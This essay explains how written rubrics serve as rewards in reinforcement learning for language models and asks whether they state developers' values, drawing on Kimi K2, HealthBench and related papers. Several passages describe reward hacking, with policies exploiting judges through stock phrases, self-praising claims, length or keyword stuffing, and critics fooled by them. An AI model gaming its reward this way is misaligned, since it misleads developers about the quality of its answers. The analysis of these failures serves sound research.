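# Reinforcement-Learning Rubrics as Readable Statements of Developer Values

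## How does a written rubric become a reward?

Companies that build language models train them in stages. In the first stage a network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Later stages turn that predictor into an assistant, and one of them is reinforcement learning: the model answers a prompt, some procedure gives the answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high numbers become more probable. Researchers call the number the reward. The model under training is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every answer it might give, and each answer it gives during training is a rollout. (When the model works as an agent, searching the web or editing files, a rollout is the whole sequence of actions.)

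At this stage a developer's wishes reach the model through the reward, so it matters how that number is calculated. For code, it can come from a unit test, a small program that runs the submitted code on known inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. For a sum, it is enough to compare the model's answer with the known one. These checks take little computing power and give the same result every time, but they only work when a program can recognise success, so they can't be used to judge whether advice to a worried patient was complete and tactful.

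For open-ended answers, developers have mostly relied on a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and that network's output serves as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works on anything people can compare, but it leaves no readable account of the standard for a good answer. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, pointed out that RLHF typically uses at least tens of thousands of human labels, and that even publishing them would reveal little about the training objective, because no one can grasp the combined effect of so many labels. Reward models also tend to pick up superficial features. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, list response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases.

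A rubric replaces the learned standard with a written one. It is a list of criteria in ordinary language, often with weights. A checklist is a rubric whose items are all yes-or-no questions. Another language model, the judge, reads each response and decides which criteria it meets. This extends automatic scoring to tasks that no unit test covers, though the judge can make mistakes. Anyone who has the rubric can read the standard used to score responses.

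### The training loop

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published their prompts, their rubrics and most of their settings, so their method is a convenient example of the loop.

The loop starts from a prompt and its rubric. One medical prompt describes a 50-year-old man with severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is far too acidic) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria. Two have a weight of 5 and require the response to apply the standard dosing formula and to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the four hours. Explaining why doctors correct the imbalance only partly at first has a weight of 4, and three other criteria have weights of 3 or 2. The seventh has a weight of −1 and concerns a failure to mention the danger of overcorrection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, not a physician, generated this rubric and the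 other medical ones from reference answers. OpenAI's o3-mini did the same for a science set. Each set covers about 20,000 prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria each.

Next the policy, here the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, answers the same prompt sixteen times. Because sampling is partly random, the answers differ, and the algorithm learns from these differences.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then grades the rollouts. When it grades each criterion separately, it gives roughly 120 verdicts per prompt (sixteen rollouts times seven or eight criteria). In *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend a separate call to the judge for every criterion, so that a good impression on one does not affect the verdict on the next. How closely such verdicts follow the wording of the criteria is a large, separate question.

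Aggregation turns the verdicts on one rollout into one number. Write c_j = 1 if the rollout meets criterion j and c_j = 0 if it does not, and let w_j be the weight of that criterion. The reward is the normalised weighted sum

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

which is the share of the available points that the rollout earned. With equal weights it reduces to the fraction of criteria passed, the version that *RubricArmor* (2026) uses. With a single criterion that a program checks, it reduces to the unit test, and for this reason Gunjal and colleagues describe training on verifiable answers as a special case of training on rubrics. They also tried an implicit variant, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10, with no formula at all.

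Criteria for what a response should *not* do need separate handling, and in practice the handling is inconsistent. For training with the explicit formula, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the generated numbers with a fixed weight for each category of criterion: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. A footnote explains that the pitfall weight is positive because they phrase pitfalls as merits ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a pass adds to the score. Yet the sample rubrics in the same paper give pitfalls a weight of −1, and the one about bicarbonate describes the fault itself, that the response does not mention the risk. With that wording, −1 makes sense, and +0.9 would reward the policy for omitting the warning. A reader therefore needs both the sign and the wording to interpret a pitfall criterion.

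Negative weights also make the denominator too small if it is the sum of all weights. The six merits in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 22 points, and the pitfall brings the sum down to 21, so a flawless answer would score 22/21, which is more than 1. Rao and Callison-Burch avoid this by dividing by the positive weights only and then clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1. Under their rule, a flawless answer gets 22/22, and an answer with every merit that still omits the danger gets 21/22. The drawback is that clipping gives an answer whose penalties outweigh its merits the same 0 as an answer with no merits and no faults.

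The last step is the update. Most of the recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older and still common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, and treats anything above the estimate as good news. GRPO does without the additional network and compares each rollout with its siblings. If the rollouts for one prompt have rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

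A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The algorithm raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative one. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so the algorithm treats the sentence that earned the points the same as the filler around it. To limit how far the policy moves, the algorithm caps how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it penalizes the policy for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. The updated policy then answers new prompts, and the loop repeats. Gunjal and colleagues ran this loop for 300 steps.

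### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a patient asks about a new medicine, and the rubric has three criteria: the response is accurate (A, weight 5), warns of a side effect (B, weight 3), and uses a short list (C, weight 1). The policy gives four answers, which are all accurate but differ on B and C.

| Criteria passed | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9/9 = 1.00 | +0.22 | +1.26 |
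| A, B | 8/9 = 0.89 | +0.11 | +0.63 |
| A, C | 6/9 = 0.67 | −0.11 | −0.63 |
| A | 5/9 = 0.56 | −0.22 | −1.26 |

The mean reward is 7/9, or about 0.78, and the standard deviation is about 0.176 when the squared differences are averaged over all four responses. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify whether to divide by four or by three, and dividing by three gives advantages of about 1.10 and 0.55. The update makes the two answers with a warning more likely and the two without one less likely. Even an accurate answer that earned two thirds of the points becomes less likely, because its reward is below the group's mean.

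The advantage therefore depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose that later in training, three of the four answers pass all the criteria and the fourth passes only A and B. The fourth answer's reward is still 8/9, but the mean is now 35/36 and the standard deviation has shrunk to about 0.048, so its advantage is −1.73. An identical answer earlier received +0.63. The answer's only fault is the missing list, the least important item on the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

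Gunjal and colleagues divide by Σ w_j so that rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Within one group that sum is constant, so dividing by the standard deviation also cancels it. Raw scores of 9, 8, 6 and 5 points therefore give exactly the advantages in the table. Only the proportions between the weights can affect a GRPO update, so a developer who doubled every weight in the rubric would not change it.

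### From a constitution to checklists

Training with written standards predates the loop above, and the text has come to determine the reward more directly over time. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote on the order of ten principles. In the first phase, a model criticised and revised its own answers using principles drawn at random, and the researchers trained a model on the revisions. In the second phase, a model compared pairs of answers to harmful prompts and chose the better one according to a principle. Those choices, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. The principles were short enough for anyone to read, which was one of the stated aims, but they affected the reward only through what the preference model had learned from the comparisons.

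OpenAI's contribution two years later took out some of those steps. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what harm is. They wanted to specify, for instance, that a refusal should contain a short apology and should not judge the user. So they broke their policy down into yes-or-no propositions about a response ("contains a short apology", "expresses an unambiguous statement of inability to comply"), and a grading model estimated the probability that each was true. The total reward was

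R_total = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

where R_rm is the score of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, and the φ_i are mostly those probabilities. This looks a lot like a rubric, with the difference that nobody wrote down the weights. Mu and colleagues fitted them to synthetic examples, so that a perfect refusal would outrank a preachy one and a preachy one would outrank compliance with a dangerous request. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness the resulting model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety data. A model trained for helpfulness alone already reached 95.8, so the improvement over doing nothing special was modest.

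In July 2025 two papers made the rubric specific to each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues dropped the preference-trained reward model and used the rubric for the entire reward. Their main baseline was a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with that baseline, their best variant, the implicit one, gained up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench result may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the finished models, and a policy could have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem, since a program can check which letter the model chose.

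Gunjal and colleagues also tested how much it matters that a rubric is written for the specific prompt. Applying the same four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise, helpful) to every prompt worked less well than using a rubric made for each one. In a separate run on HealthBench prompts, training with rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics a model wrote without the reference answer. Model-written rubrics were thus about as useful as human-written ones when the model had a good reference answer to work from.

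The other July paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), took its prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each of 130,000 instructions, a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, examined several answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and rated the importance of each item from 0 to 100. The same model then scored every response on every item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores for each. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains the letter R three times, the program's result was included in the average. The response's final score was the mean of its item scores, weighted by importance.

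The researchers then used the scores differently from the GRPO loop. The policy produced two answers per prompt, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some checklist item. They labelled the higher-scoring answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trained on the pairs by direct preference optimisation, a method that uses only which of the two answers is better. The size of the scores therefore affects which pairs are kept, but not the training that follows. Checklist feedback was the only method compared that improved the starting model on all five benchmarks. The paper's title slightly overstates the results, since Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model, beat the checklists by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, though it made the model worse on two tests of exact instruction-following.

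### How common the method is in 2026

Among researchers, training on rubrics has become ordinary. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tabulate nineteen methods, with Constitutional AI as the oldest. Four of them train agents and another four deal with images or speech, and nine use GRPO or an extension of it. Much of the newest work takes the loop for granted and asks how to get better rubrics. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats writing a rubric as a research task that calls for gathering outside knowledge, and in one version the policy writes the criteria for its own training. *Rubricon* (2026) holds the training recipe fixed, swaps one rubric generator for another, and finds that its own refined rubrics yield a better Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench at every checkpoint tested. (Here too a single model,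 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, graded both the training rollouts and the final test.)

Commercial use is harder to establish. Shan and Shao report that technical reports for four production model families from Chinese developers, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. According to their summary, DeepSeek reports rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify, and the GLM-5 report lists criteria for chat and role-play that include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. They add that the documentation is often partial. This suggests that several leading developers use the method for some part of training, but the survey does not establish how large that part is or which criteria they use.

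### Criteria, scores and behaviour

In the example of the patient's question, criterion B, "warns of a side effect", is one of the stated criteria, which are the rubric's written conditions for earning a reward. If the judge also passes answers that merely tell the patient to see a doctor if anything feels wrong, the assigned scores, meaning the rewards that rollouts actually received, favour something that isn't in the text. The scores don't determine the trained behaviour, meaning what the policy does after training. The policy may learn to give real warnings, because most of the answers that passed contained one. It may instead learn to end every medical answer with the stock sentence about the doctor, even when no medicine is involved.

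Either gap can occur without the other. Even if a judge applies every criterion exactly as written, the policy could still find answers that satisfy the list but serve the patient badly, because the list left something out. A judge that errs at random may do little harm, since the average reward over thousands of rollouts can still favour real warnings. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports both problems in rubric-based training, incomplete rubrics and mistaken verdicts, and concludes that a higher rubric score does not necessarily mean a better response.

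Evidence about the written rubric, the grader's scores, or the trained model's behavior is therefore only indirect evidence about the other two. Gunjal and colleagues published their rubrics, so anyone can read that the answer on bicarbonate should mention the danger of overcorrection. But a reader would need the training logs to check whether GPT-4o-mini withheld points from answers that left it out, and would have to ask the finished model the question to see whether it mentions the danger.

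## In what sense does a rubric state values?

A criterion states a value when it ranks one acceptable response above another on grounds that facts alone do not settle. Nearly every grader ranks a true answer above a false one, so a reader learns very little about the developer from a criterion that only separates those two. Readers learn more from criteria that distinguish between answers a sensible person could have given.

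The test compares two acceptable answers that differ only in whether they meet the criterion. The criterion states a value if two people who agree on every relevant fact, including how each answer would affect its readers, could still disagree about which answer should score higher.

### Three criteria under the test

Whether a factual criterion expresses a value judgment depends on the prompt as well as the criterion's wording. For example, "The response states that insulin lowers blood sugar" looks purely factual. If a patient asked what insulin does, a reply that leaves this out has not answered the question, so the criterion merely separates answers from non-answers. If the patient asked whether insulin has to be kept in the fridge, a reply could be correct and complete without mentioning blood sugar, yet it would score lower than one that did. In that case, someone has decided that patients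 should get background they didn't ask for, and two pharmacists who agree about insulin could disagree about that decision.

"The response advises seeing a professional" is a mixed case. Let p be the probability that a symptom has a serious cause, L the harm of missing that cause, and c the cost of a visit to the doctor. Roughly, the advice is worth giving when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

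Medicine can supply p. It can also say a good deal about what a missed illness does to people and how long they sit in waiting rooms, but it can't say how many wasted visits are worth one illness caught in time. If the serious cause is present in one patient in a thousand, the criterion makes sense only to someone who counts a missed case as more than a thousand times as bad as a visit. If it is present in every second patient, hardly anyone would object. The rarer the danger, the more the criterion depends on a value. (A developer may also want the sentence for legal protection, which is a separate motive altogether.)

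The third criterion, that a response must not open with a compliment, is a value judgment. Adding "Good question!" to the start of a good answer doesn't change the information in it. A survey could show that most users enjoy the compliment, but a developer could accept that result and still forbid the compliment as flattery.

This evaluative criterion is also the easiest of the three to check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sorts criteria into verifiable ones, for which the judge extracts a specific value from the response, and fuzzy ones, for which it estimates how much credit the response deserves. This distinction is about how the judge reaches a verdict, not whether the criterion is factual or evaluative. A judge can usually tell whether an answer begins with a compliment, but the rule against doing so still expresses a value judgment.

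Every criterion passes the test to some extent, because somebody chose to include it. The test is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much people would still disagree about a criterion if they agreed on all the facts.

### Listing, weighting, pass marks and omissions

Values enter a rubric most visibly through the choice of what to list. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics during training, includes a short example in one of its prompts. A response gets +1 for acknowledging the user's premise, −2 for sycophancy and +3 for identifying and refusing a harmful instruction. These lines are placeholders in a template, so they aren't evidence of what any developer wants, but they illustrate how the choice of items reflects values. Someone who regards acknowledging the premise as padding would have left that item out.

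A rubric's weights also express values, because they determine how much of one item offsets another. Under the specimen rubric, a refusal wrapped in flattery earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, the same as a response that politely acknowledges the premise and then carries out the harmful instruction. Few people would defend that equivalence if they saw it written out, but it follows from the weights.

Developers set some of the weights outside the rubric, where someone reading only the rubric wouldn't see them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, multiplies the rubric score by 0.5 and adds separate scores for format (0.2), citations (0.2) and tool use (0.1), so half of the nominal weight goes to things the rubric doesn't cover. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent, combines a rubric score with a rule-based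 check in a ratio of nine to one.

A developer can also refuse to trade one quality against another. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes correctness as a prerequisite for all further optimisation, on the ground that a polished response with factual errors can mislead. Under a strict prerequisite, no amount of warmth can make up for an error, as it could in a weighted sum. The report describes this training stage without a formula, so it is unclear whether Z.ai applied a strict prerequisite or a weighted sum.

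The pass mark is easier to overlook. A judge that accepts "see a doctor if it gets worse" as advising a professional rewards different medical advice from one that requires telling the user to make an appointment, though the text of the criterion may be the same in both cases. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of training agents to act safely, used 200 training examples to compare a human-revised rubric with versions written by GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro and a Qwen model, all applied to the same rollouts. The scoring patterns were broadly similar, but the human-revised rubric was generally stricter. GPT-5.1 came closest to it, with a weighted average error of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five separate times, its versions differed from one another by 0.120 on what appears to be the same scale. If the scales match, the random variation between GPT-5.1's versions was about as large as its difference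 from the human-revised rubric.

For fuzzy criteria, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* has several frontier models grade each response and trains the judge to reproduce the median credit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* deliberately relaxes the standard, with instructions meant to stop the judge from failing a prediction over details that nobody could reproduce, such as timestamps. Excusing those errors is sensible, and it is also a decision about which errors count.

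Omissions are the hardest to interpret. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) prints the instructions given to a model that writes rubrics. They include a requirement that most criteria should not quickly become "yes" for every candidate response, because in group-relative training a criterion that all the rollouts pass has no effect on their advantages. If the policy is already reliably polite, a sensible author drops politeness from the rubric. A missing criterion can therefore mean that the developer doesn't care about the quality, that the policy already has it, that another part of training handles it, or that nobody thought of it.

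The same instructions call for criteria that still distinguish between responses when all of them are broadly acceptable. This nearly matches the definition of a value statement given above, though the purpose is purely technical. As a policy makes fewer factual errors, criteria about facts do less to separate its answers, and more of the training signal has to come from preferences among good answers.

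### Kimi K2's rubrics

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, printed some of the rubrics it trained with in an appendix to its July 2025 technical report, *Kimi K2*. These rubrics applied to prompts without a checkable answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, then acted as its own critic, comparing them in pairs to rank them. Moonshot gave the critic three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics represent what Moonshot calls the assistant's "fundamental values". The prescriptive rubrics are meant to eliminate reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to capture. The third set, which Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction, is not in the appendix.

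Each core rubric is a short paragraph. *Clarity and Relevance* favours succinct responses that still meet the user's intent, in brief paragraphs or compact lists, and disfavours unnecessary detail and long itemised lists. It also requires one well-defined answer when the user expects a choice. This last requirement clearly passes the test for a value. A verdict and a careful comparison would both be acceptable responses to someone who asks which of two job offers to accept, and no fact about the jobs determines which kind of help is better.

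*Conversational Fluency and Engagement* favours responses that go beyond answering the question. They offer relevant observations, ask follow-up questions judiciously, adapt their tone, and handle hypothetical or personal questions gracefully. This conflicts with the first rubric, under which an insight nobody asked for counts as unnecessary detail rather than engagement. The appendix gives no weights for resolving the conflict. Moonshot writes that some rubrics can be mandatory but that the model keeps the flexibility to weigh them against its "internal priors", which came in part from the preference datasets used to train it as a critic. The appendix therefore lists the qualities Moonshot wants, but how they are traded off depends on the critic's parameters.

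*Objective and Grounded Interaction* concerns tone, although its name suggests a criterion about truth. It disfavours unwarranted flattery and metacommentary, meaning remarks about the structure of the query, its odd mixture of topics or the conversation itself. If a user's question confuses two different things, pointing this out is a comment on the query's structure, but it may also be the most useful thing to tell the user. The rubric has no exception for such cases. A critic might well treat the remark as substance and let it pass, but the wording doesn't guarantee this.

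The prescriptive set, as printed, has two rules, one of which forbids a response to begin by complimenting the user or the question. The core rubric already discourages unwarranted praise anywhere in a response, but this rule forbids even deserved praise in the opening words. A critic must use judgement to decide whether praise is warranted, but needs almost none to apply this rule.

The other rule, *Explicit Justification*, covers any sentence explaining why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request. The entry describes such sentences but doesn't forbid them. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, a blog post about the model's training, adds "[Avoid]" before the rule when quoting it. Moonshot surely meant this, but the word is the blogger's. As with the pitfall criteria of Gunjal and colleagues, readers have to infer whether what the rule describes counts for or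 against a response.

The appendix ends with a limitations section, in which Moonshot warns that its framework may favour confident, assertive responses even when the matter is ambiguous or subjective. Moonshot attributes this to two constraints. One is the preference for a single clear answer, which appears in the core rubrics. The other is a ban on self-assessments, disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", which Moonshot says comes from the prescriptive rules. But neither of the printed prescriptive rules contains this ban. One prohibits explaining why a response is good, which covers self-praise, but admitting doubt is nearly the opposite. Moonshot may have used more prescriptive rules than it printed, the critic may have applied the rule against self-justification too broadly, or the caveat may be loosely worded. The penalty on hedging is arguably the most consequential preference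 in the appendix, and a reader who stopped at the end of the rubrics would not know about it.

The core rubrics are presented as a statement of fundamental values, but they mostly concern manners. None of the printed criteria addresses whether a response is true, could hurt someone, or treats people fairly. Moonshot writes that the framework is meant to serve helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety, yet the core rubrics don't mention creativity, factuality or safety.

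Moonshot did still train for truth and safety. Elsewhere in the report, it describes a separate judge that looks for factual claims unsupported by the material the model was given. For safety, a judge with a task-specific rubric decides whether an adversarial prompt succeeded in getting an unsafe response, but the description of the safety training doesn't include that rubric's wording. The report also describes a penalty on responses that exceed a token budget, which Moonshot justifies by the cost of running the model. Like the rubric on clarity, this penalty favors shorter answers. The model's tendency to give short answers may therefore be partly due to cost, which readers couldn't learn from the rubric text.

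### Values or patches?

Moonshot's own description of its prescriptive rules suggests that they may be defenses against reward hacking more than statements of values. If a response ends by claiming that it has fully met the request, the critic may believe the claim and raise the score, so a developer who notices this writes a rule against it. On this view, the ban on self-justification reveals a weakness of the critic and very little about how Moonshot thinks an assistant should talk. The blog post on Kimi K2 also calls the prescriptive rubrics defensive and suggests that keeping the rules few and tightly defined leaves less room for hacking.

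There is good evidence that much rubric writing consists of patching, in which criteria are added to stop a model from earning reward through bad habits. The instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* call for criteria that a policy cannot satisfy with templates, keyword stuffing or excessive length. *AMARIS* automates the patching. A model examines individual rollouts, identifies the rubric flaw that might be encouraging a bad habit, and proposes an amendment, such as a new one-point penalty. Its prompt lists, as one such flaw, a rubric that rewards verbosity and so produces long-winded answers. If the system then added a penalty on length, a reader could wrongly conclude that the developer dislikes long answers, when the penalty only corrects an earlier criterion that rewarded length too much.

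Patches also distort how much space a text gives each issue. Developers add them where the policy misbehaved, which has little to do with how much they care about the issue. One of the five rubrics that Moonshot printed is devoted to opening compliments and none to lying, but that doesn't mean Moonshot considers compliments the worse fault.

All of this weakens the case for reading rubrics as convictions, but it doesn't make the patches neutral. A developer who calls something a trick must already think that the score should depend on something else. The rule against self-justification assumes that a response shouldn't gain credit by describing its own merits, which is debatable. And if the critic ranks responses with opening compliments lower, the policy learns to avoid compliments, whether Moonshot finds them distasteful or merely exploitable. A patch is thus a value statement by the test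 above, because it ranks acceptable responses on grounds that facts don't settle.

The objection does block the step from "this text rewards X over Y" to "the developer believes X is better than Y". The clearest example is Moonshot's discussion of hedging. Moonshot says its framework favours confident answers, but it lists this as a limitation and adds that future versions may handle calibrated uncertainty more finely. Inferring from the framework that Moonshot believes confident answers are better would therefore get its view backwards.

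One way to separate criteria that reflect a developer's convictions from those that only patch weaknesses in the judge is to ask whether the developer would keep them if no judge could be fooled. The rule against opening compliments would probably survive, since the core rubrics already discourage flattery. It is much harder to say whether the rule against self-justification would. The design of some systems provides partial evidence. *AMARIS*, for example, distinguishes an anchor set of criteria, whose text the system may not alter, from an adaptive set that it may rewrite during training. An anchor criterion is better evidence of a lasting commitment than an adaptive one, although a developer could also freeze a criterion just to keep training stable.

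### How the form of the text matters

Kimi K2's rubrics, Constitutional AI, the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, and HealthBench each use a different form to write down a standard, and the form affects how much a reader can learn about values from the text.

| Text | What one entry looks like | Relative importance | What the judge must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A general principle, such as preferring the less harmful response | Not stated | The meaning of "harmful" in the case at hand |
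| Rule-based rewards | A yes-or-no proposition, such as "contains a short apology" | Weights fitted to a ranking of example responses | Whether the proposition is true |
| HealthBench | A specific point about one health conversation | Points on each criterion | Whether the response meets it |
| *Kimi K2* | A paragraph describing a quality, or a short rule | Left to the critic | The meaning of the quality and its balance with the others |

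A constitutional principle such as "choose the less harmful response" is openly a value judgment. It is also so general that two developers with very different ideas of harm could both adopt it, which was part of Mu and colleagues' complaint.

OpenAI's own propositions are the opposite. "Contains a short apology" is precise, but it doesn't state a value on its own, because an apology could count for or against a response. OpenAI expressed the value by ranking the example responses it used to fit the weights. If it had published the propositions without the ranking, readers would have learned which features of a refusal mattered to OpenAI, but not whether it wanted them.

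HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, is the most explicit about exchange rates, because each criterion comes with its points. But a single criterion can look like plain medical content. If one item rewards a response for asking how long a fever has lasted, this may be no more than good practice for that case. If hundreds of items across many conversations reward asking before advising, they amount to a view about how a health assistant should behave, though no single line states it. (HealthBench is also a test in the first place, so its text is evidence about what OpenAI chose to measure, and only indirectly about what it rewarded in training.)

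Shan and Shao express this difference in notation by treating a constitution as a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), fixed before anyone has seen a prompt, and the rubric for a prompt x as an instance of the conditional distribution P(R | x). They present this as a way to organise the field and don't claim that real systems do exact Bayesian updating. Because a prompt-specific rubric states only how a commitment applies to one prompt, readers have to infer the commitment itself from many samples. A general text states the commitment directly and leaves the judge to apply it. Kimi K2's core rubrics are closer to a constitution, although they concern style more than conduct and give the critic somewhat more detail.

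### What developers printed in 2026

Three technical reports from 2026, by DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, describe using language models as judges in training, but they publish less of the standard those judges apply than the Kimi K2 report did. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and used the policy itself as the judge. It describes this change in one paragraph and gives no criteria.

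The *GLM-5* report goes a little further by naming the dimensions of its general training: correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality. It describes emotionally intelligent responses as empathetic, insightful and close to natural human communication. It also describes using human-written responses as examples of style, because training only on model-written ones tends to produce verbose and formulaic prose. These are recognisable values, but the report doesn't give the criteria used to judge them. It lists rules, outcome reward models and language-model evaluators as the sources of reward, and does not say whether the evaluators worked from written rubrics. The report includes a sample checklist for a coding test, with items such as whether the user of a drawing tool can choose the brush's colour and thickness. That checklist is part of an evaluation, so it doesn't show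 what Z.ai rewarded in training.

Moonshot published less about the rubrics for a later model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot extended rubric-based judging from conversation to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or web pages. The judges follow "Kimi's internal value criteria", such as helpfulness, readiness of response, relevance to the context, an appropriate level of detail, the aesthetic quality of what the model produces, and strict instruction-following. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different contexts to keep the policy from overfitting to any one of them. Its account of these judges doesn't include the rubrics' wording, weights or pass marks, so a reader can see only roughly which criteria Moonshot uses.

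Of the 2026 reports from large developers considered here, *Qwen-AgentWorld*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes closest to publishing its grading standard. It defines the five dimensions on which the judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5. But the task is to predict what a software environment will do next, so disagreements are mostly about accuracy rather than about what makes an answer good.

DeepSeek and Moonshot describe training their 2026 models on rubrics, but those descriptions don't include the criteria. Z.ai names only the broad dimensions it optimised. Among American developers, Anthropic published its principles in 2022 and OpenAI its refusal propositions in 2024, both in research papers. The production models that Shan and Shao list are all Chinese, so their survey doesn't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has published the rubrics behind a current model.

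## Whose values do the criteria express?

Someone other than the developer often writes the rubric, so the values in it may not be the developer's own. The criteria can come from contracted experts, a separate language model or the policy itself, and how much the developer still decides depends on which source it uses.

### Developer staff

When staff write the criteria, the developer decides everything except how the judge will apply them. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles of Constitutional AI, for example, and Moonshot's data team wrote one of the three sets of rubrics for Kimi K2.

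Staff can't write a new list of criteria for each of 20,000 prompts, so the criteria they write tend to be few and general. The four generic criteria that Gunjal and colleagues tried are typical. These produced weaker results, which the researchers attribute to general criteria missing what a particular prompt requires and the common ways of getting it wrong. The criteria that most clearly belong to the developer may therefore not train the best model, which gives developers a practical reason to let someone else write them.

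### Physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench is a test, but Gunjal and colleagues also used its criteria as a reward in one run. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the criteria. A language-model pipeline generated most of the test's conversations, which were then filtered for relevance, realism and consistency. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each remaining conversation, about 48,000 criteria in all. OpenAI thus controlled the format and the supply of conversations, and left the medical judgment to the physicians.

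HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians validated, for critical behaviour such as sending a patient to hospital in an emergency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians on whether a response met one of these criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people guessing at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians did better than chance but were far from unanimous. OpenAI's analysis, apparently using a different measure, put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%.

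Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts (81.8%) depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and consistent differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4%. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference.

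These figures measure agreement about whether a response meets a criterion. Physicians had no way to record an objection to the criterion itself. The figures also leave out the thousands of criteria written for single conversations, which didn't go through the same consensus process. So nobody can infer from these figures how many of the 262 physicians would endorse a given HealthBench criterion.

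Experts may also write down a standard that they don't follow. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical test from Alibaba for which 141 physicians prepared 2,500 cases with thirty yes-or-no criteria each, and a second physician reviewed every case. Physicians at leading hospitals then answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers, which met 34% of the criteria on average. Physicians writing by hand probably leave out much that they know, and most of those who answered were junior. Even so, the criteria describe what physicians think a full answer should contain, which is much more than physicians wrote when asked.

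The physicians wrote the criteria, but Alibaba made several decisions itself. It fixed the number of criteria at thirty after a pilot and gave them equal weight, so omitting a drug warning lowers the score as much as omitting a courtesy. It also dropped cases on which existing models scored above 50%, so its selection determined which of the physicians' criteria remained in the test.

### Language models

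Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics from reference answers, asking for 7 to 20 self-contained items per prompt. The average was 7.5, which suggests that the models usually stopped near the minimum. The models chose each item's category, and the researchers set the weight of each category by hand. One of their principles for the rubrics, that factual correctness must outweigh stylistic clarity, is a value judgment that applies to every prompt.

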